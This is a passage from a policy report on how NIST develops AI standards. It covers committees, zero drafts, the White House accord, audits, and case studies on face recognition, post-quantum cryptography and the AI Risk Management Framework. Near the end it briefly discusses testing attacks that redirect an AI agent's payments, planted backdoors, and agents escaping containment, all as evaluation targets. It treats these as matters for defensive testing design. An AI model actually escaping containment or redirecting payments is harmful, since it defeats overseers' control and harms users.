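These rules set out which standards agencies should prefer, and they place no duty on companies. For example, a federal agency buying a system to rank emergency calls on a military base should look first for a consensus standard on robustness, and could use the ISO/IEC 24029 series where it applies. There is apparently no comparable standard for resilience, so the agency may write its own test or borrow a NIST guideline.

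Section 22A of the NIST Act, which Congress added through the National AI Initiative Act, requires NIST to support standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI and to take part in developing AI standards. Those standards are meant to reflect the state of the technology and to come from open, consensus-based processes. NIST's standards work therefore has a firmer legal basis than CAISI, and NIST would have to continue it even if the Commerce Department closed the centre.

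### Who sits on the committees

Much of the work takes place in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint technical committee. Its members are countries, with one vote each. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) casts the US vote after a national committee of companies, agencies and other organisations has agreed on a position. NIST is one participant among many. Its slides list 15 projects or series to which it contributes, mostly in SC 42, and several bear directly on the work of a reliability centre:

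| ISO/IEC project | Subject |
|---|---|
| 25570 | Assessing the reliability of AI systems |
| 42119 series | Testing AI, with two parts on red teaming |
| 25870 | A data format for reporting AI incidents, for which NIST supplies an editor |
| 42007 | Schemes for checking that AI systems conform to requirements |
| 27090 | Security of AI systems (in a separate subcommittee on security) |

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have their own AI committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. These can carry more legal weight than SC 42's, because once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. NIST has no vote in JTC 21, though American companies can take part through their European offices.

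At IEEE, an engineers' association, the voters are individuals or organisations, depending on the project, rather than countries. At least 75% of the voting group must return a ballot, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve.

Taking part in any of these committees takes staff time. If an expert costs an employer $250,000 a year and spends a quarter of their time on one project, three years of work cost nearly $190,000 before travel. Covering 15 projects at that rate would cost about $940,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large AI company, but it is almost a tenth of CAISSI's annual budget.

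Large companies can send more people to standards committees than universities, cities or consumer groups can. A multinational can also place employees in several national delegations, which weakens the protection that one vote per country ought to give. These companies have a reason to prefer standards about management procedures over standards that set thresholds their products could fail. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, and a company can comply without reaching any particular robustness score.

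The companies argue that they understand the systems best and will have to apply whatever the committee agrees. If they reject a voluntary standard, it may go unused. That is a good reason to include them on the committee, but not to let them outnumber everyone else. A-119's balance rule does not help a consumer group that cannot afford to attend. The EU pays organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms to take part in European standards work, and a federal centre could support a few independent experts in the same way.

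### The Zero Drafts pilot

People involved in AI standards have repeatedly complained to NIST that standards take too long and that the committees lack many kinds of necessary expertise. Fixing one problem can make the other worse, since a wider group takes longer to agree.

In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project to produce "zero drafts", which are detailed draft standards that it writes with public input and then offers to a standards body. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, uses the comments to write a draft, revises it and submits it. People can contribute by email or at listening sessions without joining a committee. The standards body can change the text or reject it.

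NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered. One was documentation for datasets and models, and the other was AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It set aside a map of AI concepts and a draft on the risks of synthetic content.

The documentation project is further along. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) set out the structure in September 2025, and a full first draft followed in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the draft contains templates for describing datasets and models consistently, which may help organisations that cannot afford to develop their own. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST said the next version might be the last.

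The testing project matters more for a reliability centre but has moved more slowly. NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, in July 2025 but still had no full draft a year later. The planned standard will be a general framework for setting requirements and objectives, without a focus on specific test methods. It could include the principle that testers should report uncertainty, but it is unlikely to explain how to calculate it.

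Neither document seems to have reached a standards body by early December 2026. NIST took 16 months to produce one first draft, so there is no evidence yet that the pilot saves time. It still could, because an ISO committee may skip the working-draft stage when a proposal comes with a mature text. Wider consultation is a more certain benefit of the pilot.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. According to NIST, the initiative aims for agents to act securely on behalf of users and work with one another. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists three consultations from the first months: a request for information on securing agents, with comments due on 9 March; listening sessions on what prevents organisations from adopting AI; and a paper on agent identity, with comments due on 2 April.

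The identity paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, for example, the bank needs to know which agent it is, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a NIST talk in November on the feedback and next steps.

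The initiative has produced questions and many answers, but apparently no standard. It may also have to follow choices that companies make first. According to NIST's slides, developers sometimes create technical protocols for agents outside formal standards bodies. If most agents already use one company's protocol, a committee that designs a better one will have trouble getting anyone to switch.

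### The NIST AI Consortium

The consortium lets NIST work with outside organisations before a topic reaches a standards body. More than 280 organisations joined when NIST set it up as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name and widened the purpose to include innovation and adoption of AI. FedScoop saw this as part of a continuing move away from safety. The work now falls to six task groups:

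| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing zero draft | Help to write the draft standard on testing |
| Annotation for risks and validity | A toolkit for assessing AI's risks and impacts |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked set of gaps and open questions in evaluation |
| BENGAL, with the intelligence research agency IARPA | Ways to limit false information, leaks, bad reasoning and attacks when analysts use language models |
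| Documentation cards | Templates for datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared lessons on measurement in these fields |

In July, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* predicted that activities would resume "in earnest" in August. NIST has not listed any finished products from the new groups. The earlier consortium contributed to published work, including through the workshops behind NIST's report on monitoring.

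Membership has conditions that could limit criticism. Organisations sign a research agreement and may describe the consortium publicly only in a prescribed paragraph. They must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement. But a member who thinks a task group's draft is weak needs to be able to say so publicly, and the rules as written seem to forbid it.

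NIST selects qualified applicants to the consortium on a first-come, first-served basis. The consortium is not a standards body, so A-119's balance rule does not apply to it. But if most of the members behind a draft are developers, the draft may later face objections from groups that were not represented.

### How standards come into use

Purchasing is probably the quickest way to put a test into practice, because a buyer can require it in a contract without waiting for an international ballot. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI will help with USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI systems.

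According to MeriTalk, CAISI's share of the work includes choosing benchmarks, interpreting them, and testing systems in real federal tasks. The partners also plan guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. The announcements set no minimum score for suppliers, but GSA could ask every bidder for scores with confidence intervals. Many suppliers would then calculate them for other customers too.

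Sector supervisors can have a similar effect. The OCC's framework for bank examiners includes an assurance pillar that covers testing, documentation, outside suppliers and internal audit. An examiner could ask a bank how uncertain its supplier's test results are, and the bank would have to ask the supplier. Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part in NIST's consultations early, before the resulting standards influence purchasing and supervision.

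NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program checks whether laboratories are competent to carry out particular tests. The general standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, already requires them to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. An accredited AI laboratory would therefore have to evaluate this uncertainty even if SC 42's standards never mentioned it. But an accreditor needs a settled test method to check the laboratory against, and AI has few of these.

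Courts can also give weight to a voluntary document. In a negligence case, a company that ignored a widely used standard will have to explain why, though following the standard does not guarantee a win. A 2025 Texas law goes further by offering a defence to a company that finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer could meet this requirement with a vague paragraph, so its effect depends largely on how the state applies the law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

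### The White House accord

Another route is outside audit, which the federal government has now asked the largest developers to accept. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

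The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published these. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and make public a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

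The companies are probably writing the January standards. The commitment is to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will have its own, and the White House has not announced a single author for all of them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run the working group on the accord. In describing the December meeting, Stan names Clayton, his three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios of the White House science office, but nobody from NIST.

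NIST therefore has no announced role, though it may have an informal one, since the White House reportedly planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials. NIST's October practices for containing AI agents, written with two security agencies, would also be an obvious starting point for a company that has to draft controls in a few weeks. But six internal documents would not be a voluntary consensus standard, and readers could compare the companies' audits only if the documents had much in common.

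The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check, and no deadline says when an audit must be finished. In March, NIST's slides also listed conformity assessment (checking systems against requirements) among the topics that needed more scientific work before standardisation. Auditors can still check whether a company follows its own rules, but they have little basis for judging whether those rules are good enough.

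The government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models might have provided common criteria, but the White House has not published it. In a September letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups accept that officials may need to withhold some parts but ask them to release the framework's standards, requirements and structure. Auditors could use these without seeing any secret test questions.

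Some auditors want rules for their own trade. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful firms from cheaper, less careful rivals. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, and established firms would gain from rules that keep newcomers out. But they are right about the incentive, because a developer can buy the easiest audit if nobody defines a minimum.

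The government may settle some of this soon. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the accord, adopted its charter on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

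### Industry self-regulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a private body to write safety standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 but have not said how it would enforce its standards.

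The strongest argument for this plan is that the companies have the knowledge and could act quickly. Their engineers see new failures first, a small body could change a testing rule in weeks, and Congress would not have to agree on anything. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though with open questions.

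The proposed AI body would be weaker than FINRA, however. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. A company could leave the AI body whenever a rule became inconvenient. If only frontier developers belonged to it, the body would also probably fail A-119's balance test, so federal agencies would have no duty to prefer its standards.

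In June, OpenAI proposed a national framework centred on a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Stan reports that the three companies at first wanted federal oversight for their new body, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) proposes a stronger version. Its author, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks self-regulation can work but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves. Nguyen would add members from banks, health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the body rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer.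 A national laboratory or a federally funded research centre would help decide what to measure. These changes would greatly improve the body but would also remove some of the speed that makes it attractive.

### Licensed verifiers and a clearinghouse

The best argument for the licensed auditors in the draft Great American AI Act is that they would combine public authority with private expertise. Auditing firms can pay higher salaries than an agency can, several firms can compete to develop better methods, and the government can take away a bad auditor's licence. But developers might still choose the most lenient firm.

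*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Assigning auditors is meant to stop developers from looking for lenient ones and to keep auditors from losing clients when they report bad news.

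Good evidence for this idea comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment does not show how much random assignment contributed. Rechecking was also easier than it would be for AI, since a second inspector can measure the same chimney with a standard instrument.

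The clearinghouse scheme is opt-in, so the developer with the most to hide can stay out. Few firms can examine a frontier model well, so the clearinghouse may have little choice over which one to assign. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and a federal clearinghouse would face some of the same political pressure.

NIST could support any of these arrangements without regulating, by accrediting laboratories and developing test methods. Of the three, the clearinghouse deals most directly with the auditors' conflict of interest. The clearinghouse would be easiest to introduce before developers and auditors have formed long relationships, but under the accord the six companies will choose their own auditors by the end of December.

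## Three NIST programmes that went from research to standards

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than 20 years, and its work on errors across demographic groups helped lead to an international standard in 2024. That year NIST also published three encryption standards that came out of an open competition. Its AI Risk Management Framework took only two years, but it is a guideline and contains no test.

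### Face recognition: hidden photographs and named results

Face recognition software has two main uses. One-to-one verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many identification searches a collection of photographs for a match. In both, the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A false positive links two different people, and a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

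Developers anywhere can enter the tests for free. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes the procedure for the video test. The developer signs an agreement, fits its software to NIST's published programming interface, runs a validation package to check that the software works, and sends NIST an encrypted copy. NIST then runs the software, without looking inside it, on photographs the developer has never seen. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, testing is continuous, but each developer may submit only once every four months, which limits tuning by trial and error.

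Developers also have to agree to publication before they know their results. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entry and says NIST will publish results under the developer's name. A centre for AI reliability could easily copy this. Frontier developers are unlikely to send NIST their models in an encrypted package, but they could sign the same kind of agreement. Signing before the test would make it harder for them to use the consent rule in H.R. 9363 to block publication of a bad result.

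Accuracy improved quickly under this system. In 2018 NIST tested 127 algorithms from 45 developers and found "massive gains in accuracy" over five years. Machine Design reported that only 0.2% of searches failed, compared with about 4% in 2014. Much of the gain came from a general advance in neural networks, so the tests were not solely responsible, but they did let buyers see which suppliers had kept up.

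### The 2019 study of demographic differences

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured how error rates varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots and pictures from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings.

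False positives varied far more than false negatives:

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ratio between groups | 10 to more than 100 | Below 3 |
| How widespread | Most algorithms | Depends more on the algorithm |
| Highest rates by origin | West African, East African and East Asian people (application photographs) | People born in Africa and the Caribbean (border photographs) |
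| Women compared with men | 2 to 5 times higher | Often higher, with many exceptions |

Good photographs greatly reduced false negatives, but false positives differed between groups even in high-quality portraits. Grother and colleagues did not investigate the causes, but several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters.

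The study also corrected a common mistake in method. Many academic papers set the false positive rate to the same value for each group, then compared false negative rates. An airport gate uses one threshold for everybody, so that comparison leaves out the larger problem, which is that false positive rates differ between groups. Grother and colleagues kept each algorithm's threshold fixed and reported both kinds of error.

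The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replied for the suppliers, stressing that error rates were very low in absolute terms and that six suppliers had search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives. Those six algorithms are important because they show that developers can avoid the differences. The low error rates are less reassuring for large searches. If software confuses two people once in a million comparisons, a search of 100,000 strangers will produce at least one false match about 10% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095. For a group with ten times the error rate, searched against photographs of the same group, the figure is 63%. Both figures assume that a search is a series of independent comparisons, which is not how some algorithms work.

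Publishing the differences gave developers a reason to reduce them. Grother and colleagues note that although developers had received demographic results since 2017, their main incentive in the tests was still to lower false negatives overall. NIST therefore planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. By August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was advertising its demographic results from NIST's tests as well as its accuracy. The supplier's press release shows that the measure had acquired commercial value, though it doesn't prove fairness.

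### From the study to ISO/IEC 19795-10

A standard needed an agreed way to summarise the differences between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* divides people into 50 groups, based on five regions, five age ranges and two sexes, and reports several summaries of the false positive rates. Suppose three groups have rates of 1, 10 and 100 per million. The highest rate is 100 times the lowest, 10 times the geometric mean and 2.7 times the ordinary average. All three figures are correct, so without an agreed measure a supplier would tend to advertise the smallest.

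ISO and IEC were already preparing a technical report on demographic effects when NIST published its 2019 study, and they issued the report in 2021. NIST followed in 2022 with a report on summary measures. The full standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, came out in 2024, five years after the 2019 study. It covers how to estimate and report differences in performance between demographic groups, but sets no general limit on their size. Grother and colleagues had pointed out that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any biometric application.

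Buyers and legislators have had to set the limits. Biometric Update describes NIST testing as "table stakes", and sometimes an explicit requirement, for many public and private contracts. A 2022 Virginia law lets local police use only algorithms that have achieved at least 98% true positives on a relevant dataset in the NIST test, with "minimal" variation between demographic groups. The 98% threshold means little unless someone also sets the false positive rate, and the law leaves the police to decide how much variation counts as minimal.

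The best algorithms now make so few errors on good photographs that their rankings are little help in judging ordinary use. In the February 2023 search test, one developer's algorithm matched 99.88% of faces in the category with 12 million mugshots (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for another developer's algorithm, though different settings make the two figures hard to compare. By March 2026, even the 112th-ranked algorithm on border photographs missed only 1.08% of matches at a false match rate of one in a million (Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*).

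Face recognition algorithms are less accurate on photographs taken in worse conditions. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when matching a carefully posed photograph to a visa photograph. None reached 99% when matching an unposed photograph to one from a kiosk.

In August 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported narrowing gaps between developers. A month later, the one-to-one results had new leaders, but demographic differences persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). In October, NIST also tightened entry to the search test by requiring new participants to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one verification (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold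 for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). An AI centre with few staff could likewise use simple tests to decide which systems to test more intensively.

### Post-quantum cryptography: an open competition

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems such as factoring large numbers, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacement schemes for agreeing on a secret key over a public network and for signing digital messages.

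CyberArk's *NIST Publishes 3 Post-Quantum Cryptographic Standards* gives the number of initial submissions as 82. NIST accepted 69 of them as complete and then narrowed the field in public:

| Date | Candidates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 69 | First round begins |
| January 2019 | 26 | Second round begins |
| July 2020 | 15 | Seven finalists and eight alternates |
| July 2022 | 8 | Four chosen for standards and four kept for more study |
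| August 2024 | 3 | First three standards published |
| March 2025 | 1 | A fifth scheme, HQC, chosen as a backup |

Each team had to publish a full specification, working code and its own security analysis. Anyone could then attack the scheme, and the competing teams had a good reason to try. Outsiders broke several candidates within weeks.

NIST published drafts of the first standards in August 2023 and took comments before finishing them. The Federal Register (2024) lists them as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) 203, for agreeing on keys, and 204 and 205, for digital signatures, all effective on 14 August 2024. The Commerce secretary approves FIPS, and federal agencies must follow them where they apply, except in national security systems. They are therefore an exception to the rule that NIST's documents are not binding.

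The NSA has also told operators of national security systems to move to the new algorithms. Private companies adopted them without an order, and major browsers already use the FIPS 203 scheme for many web connections. Industry wanted a common standard because encryption works only if both ends of a connection use the same scheme. AI testing lacks this pressure, because two neighbouring cities can buy emergency-line systems that passed different robustness tests and both systems will still work.

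### The break of SIKE

SIKE, one of the four candidates that NIST kept for more study on 5 July 2022, was attractive because its keys were small. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

SIKE's secret was a map between two elliptic curves. To let two people agree on a key, the scheme also had to publish where the map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret map from this extra information, which the designers had believed was harmless.

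The designers had claimed that breaking this version of SIKE would be at least as hard as trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher. NIST put that effort at about 2^143 logic gates, or elementary computing steps. A processor core performs roughly 10^13 operations, or 2^43, in an hour. Even if each operation took a thousand gates, the attack used only about 2^53 gates, so the claim was too high by a factor of about 2^90, or 10^27.

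The attack supports the case for open testing, because neither SIKE's designers nor NIST's reviewers had found the flaw. It also shows how long open testing can take. The method underlying SIKE had been public since 2011, and the competition had been running for more than four years. A few months earlier Ward Beullens, another cryptographer, had broken a version of Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. A year without a successful attack is therefore modest evidence of security, and that evidence becomes stronger as more capable people try and fail.

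Public review also catches flawed attacks. In April 2024 a researcher posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten the mathematics behind FIPS 203 and 204. Other researchers found a fatal error in it in about eight days.

NIST had also chosen schemes that rest on different mathematics, in case one failed. FIPS 205 does not depend on the same problems as the other two standards, and HQC gives users an alternative to FIPS 203. A centre that recommended a single safeguard for AI agents would have no fallback if that safeguard failed.

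### Does AI safety have anything like a broken cipher?

Cryptographers can agree that a scheme is broken because they define the attack as a game. For schemes that agree on keys, the attacker receives the public key, an encrypted message, and a string that is either the real secret key or random. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any other message and then has to guess which string it is. Guessing blindly works half the time, so the attacker's advantage is:

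advantage = |Pr(correct guess) − ½|

The designers claim that an attacker needs at least a stated amount of computing to gain a meaningful advantage. A single attack that uses less computing refutes the claim, and anyone can check the attack.

Most claims about AI safety lack at least one part of this:

| | Cipher | Model that refuses weapons questions | Agent that makes payments |
|---|---|---|---|
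| Target | Published algorithm | Often a private model that changes | One frozen version of the agent |
| Attacker wins if | The guess beats chance | A grader thinks the answer is harmful | Money reaches the wrong account |
| Claimed cost of attack | A number of computing steps | Usually none | Could be hours or attempts |

Some tests of AI systems leave little room for dispute about the result. When an agent makes payments, a bank record shows whether the money moved. Testers can also check whether an agent contacted a forbidden server, and they know the right answer when they have planted a backdoor themselves. A centre could run open competitions on problems like these.

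But one successful attack would show less than it does in cryptography, because everyone expects an AI defence to fail sometimes. A useful claim would therefore have to specify how often the defence fails or how much effort an attack takes. For example, a developer could claim that a skilled team with no access to the model's weights would need at least 200 hours to redirect a payment. A team that did it in three hours would disprove that claim. Nobody yet knows how to derive the 200-hour figure from theory, whereas cryptographers can at least compare a scheme with the best known attack on a well-studied problem.

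In November 2026, NIST issued a draft of its attack taxonomy (NIST, 2026) that focuses on attacks on agents and measures against them, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy's vocabulary, which includes categories such as the attacker's goals and knowledge, would help in writing the rules of a game.

Uplift in biology or chemistry is a poor subject for an open competition. Publicly proving that someone had extracted a working recipe would be dangerous, and only experts could judge whether the recipe worked.

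### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 and gave NIST two years to produce it. NIST asked for information in July 2021, held three workshops and published two full drafts in 2022. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations and released the final version on 26 January 2023, less than a month late.

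The framework divides an organisation's work into four functions, with 72 detailed outcomes beneath them. A city with an AI system on its emergency line would follow them roughly like this:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for the system and who may switch it off.
- Map: describe the callers, the intended use, and the harm a wrong ranking could cause.
- Measure: test the system for reliability, safety, security and other properties.
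- Manage: deal with the most serious risks first, and plan for failures.

Profiles adapt this general scheme to particular uses. NIST released one for generative AI in July 2024, which covers 12 kinds of risk and suggests just over 200 actions. It published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. A related draft extends NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. KPMG expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark for diligence, although it is voluntary.

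State legislators have given the framework some legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as signed, required organisations that use high-risk AI to run a risk-management programme and named the NIST framework as one suitable basis. Legislators postponed the law in 2025. Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure requires a risk policy that considers the framework or a comparable standard, and Texas offers a legal defence to companies that follow the generative AI profile.

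Federal agencies have also built on it. In 2024 the State Department published a profile on AI and human rights, and the Department of Homeland Security organised its guidance for critical infrastructure around the four functions. Microsoft has used the same functions to structure its public reports on responsible AI.

### Does the framework change what organisations do?

There is plenty of evidence that organisations cite the framework, but very little that it changes their systems. NIST collects examples of use, but these come from organisations that chose to adopt it. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt it, so a lower failure rate among adopters would not show that the framework reduced failures. No published study appears to have compared similar organisations with and without it.

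The framework has called for plans to deal with AI incidents since 2023, yet most organisations in ISACA's 2026 survey had never run an exercise for such an incident. The survey was not limited to organisations that follow the framework, so it shows only that general practice lags behind the advice.

A centre could test this by giving 40 teams the same emergency-line system with a hidden fault, such as poor rankings for callers who feel no pain. Half the teams, chosen at random, would work through the framework before deciding whether to release the system. If 15 of the 20 teams that used the framework found the fault and only six of the others did, that would be good evidence that the process helps. Detecting a smaller effect would require more teams.

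### Process without thresholds

Critics object that an organisation can follow every step of the framework and still release a dangerous system. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes the framework as a risk management process "rather than a fixed set of controls". An organisation following it is expected to show that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance, but it sets that tolerance itself. One city could accept a system that ranks 1% of stroke calls too low, another could accept 10%, and both could report that they had followed NIST's advice.

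The usual reply is that a single threshold would make no sense, because the framework covers both film recommendations and emergency calls, and an error rate that is trivial in one would be deadly in the other. NIST also lacks both the power and the expertise to set limits for every industry. A written tolerance still helps, because a city council or a court can ask who chose it and why.

This is a good defence of the general framework but a weaker one of its profiles. A profile for a narrow use could specify a test and recommend a limit. The generative AI profile mostly lists actions, and a company can complete an action such as "evaluate the system for safety" with a very poor evaluation. The critical-infrastructure profile would be a sensible place to recommend a limit, such as a maximum time to detect a silent fault. Legislators could then give a legal defence to those who meet the limit,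 much as Virginia made permission to use face recognition depend on a score.

### Changes since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, as NIST notes on its page for version 1.0. In one affected passage, NIST asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion when deciding who works on AI risks. NIST has been revising the framework but had apparently not published a new version by early December 2026.

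Deleting a topic from the framework does not remove the risk, and a company whose chatbot spreads false medical advice still needs to deal with it. Supporters of the change can argue that a technical document should not take sides on contested social questions, and that a shorter list of concerns might attract more users.

The revision could also have legal effects without a vote by state legislators, because the Texas and Montana laws refer to the latest versions of NIST's documents. If NIST removed a risk from the generative AI profile, a company in Texas might be able to claim the defence without having considered that risk.

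The face recognition programme is less exposed to this problem. Officials could stop NIST from publishing error rates by demographic group, but editing a document would not change those rates. A centre can partly protect its work by tying its guidelines to measurements that other laboratories can repeat.

### The three programmes compared

The framework was the quickest of the three partly because its contributors did not have to agree on a measurement or a limit. The other two programmes took longer, but a buyer can use their results to reject a product. Industry had something to gain from all three programmes, so they are a poor guide to what happens when large developers do not want a test to exist.

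Testing robustness to noise and accents most resembles the face recognition programme. A centre could test emergency-line systems on recordings their developers have not seen and publish both kinds of ranking error for each group of callers. Testing agent containment is closer to the cryptography programme, because testers can check a log to see whether an agent escaped. For resilience, organisations could use a process like the framework's to choose a tolerable loss, then measure whether they stay within it.

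The table shows the number of years from the 2019 study to the ISO/IEC standard, from the call for candidates to the first encryption standards, and from the law to the published framework.

| | Face recognition differences | Post-quantum cryptography | AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the property well defined? | Yes for error rates, less so for summaries of the differences | Yes, by a mathematical game and a claimed cost of attack | Only in general terms, with tolerances left to each organisation |
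| Was the test repeatable? | Yes by NIST, but outsiders lack the photographs | Yes, by anyone with the published scheme | It has no test of its own |
| Did industry want the result? | Mostly, because good scores win contracts | Yes, because both ends of a connection need the same scheme | Yes, as voluntary guidance and sometimes a legal defence |
| How many years did it take? | 5 | Almost 8 | 2 |
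| What came out? | A standard for measuring and reporting, with no general limit | Three standards that bind federal agencies | A guideline and its profiles |

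## Keeping tests and standards current as AI systems change

AI systems change within months, so by the time a committee publishes a test, every new model may already pass it. NIST's work on face recognition and encryption took years to become standards, but human faces and the mathematics of factoring stayed the same during that time.

### How far AI moves while a committee works

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They work with METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. If the pace holds, task length grows over a delay of t months by:

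growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GLM-5.2's release to CAISI's published assessment | 31 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Comment period on NIST's uplift draft | 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| From announcing the zero drafts to the first full one | 16 months | 4.4 | 22 times |
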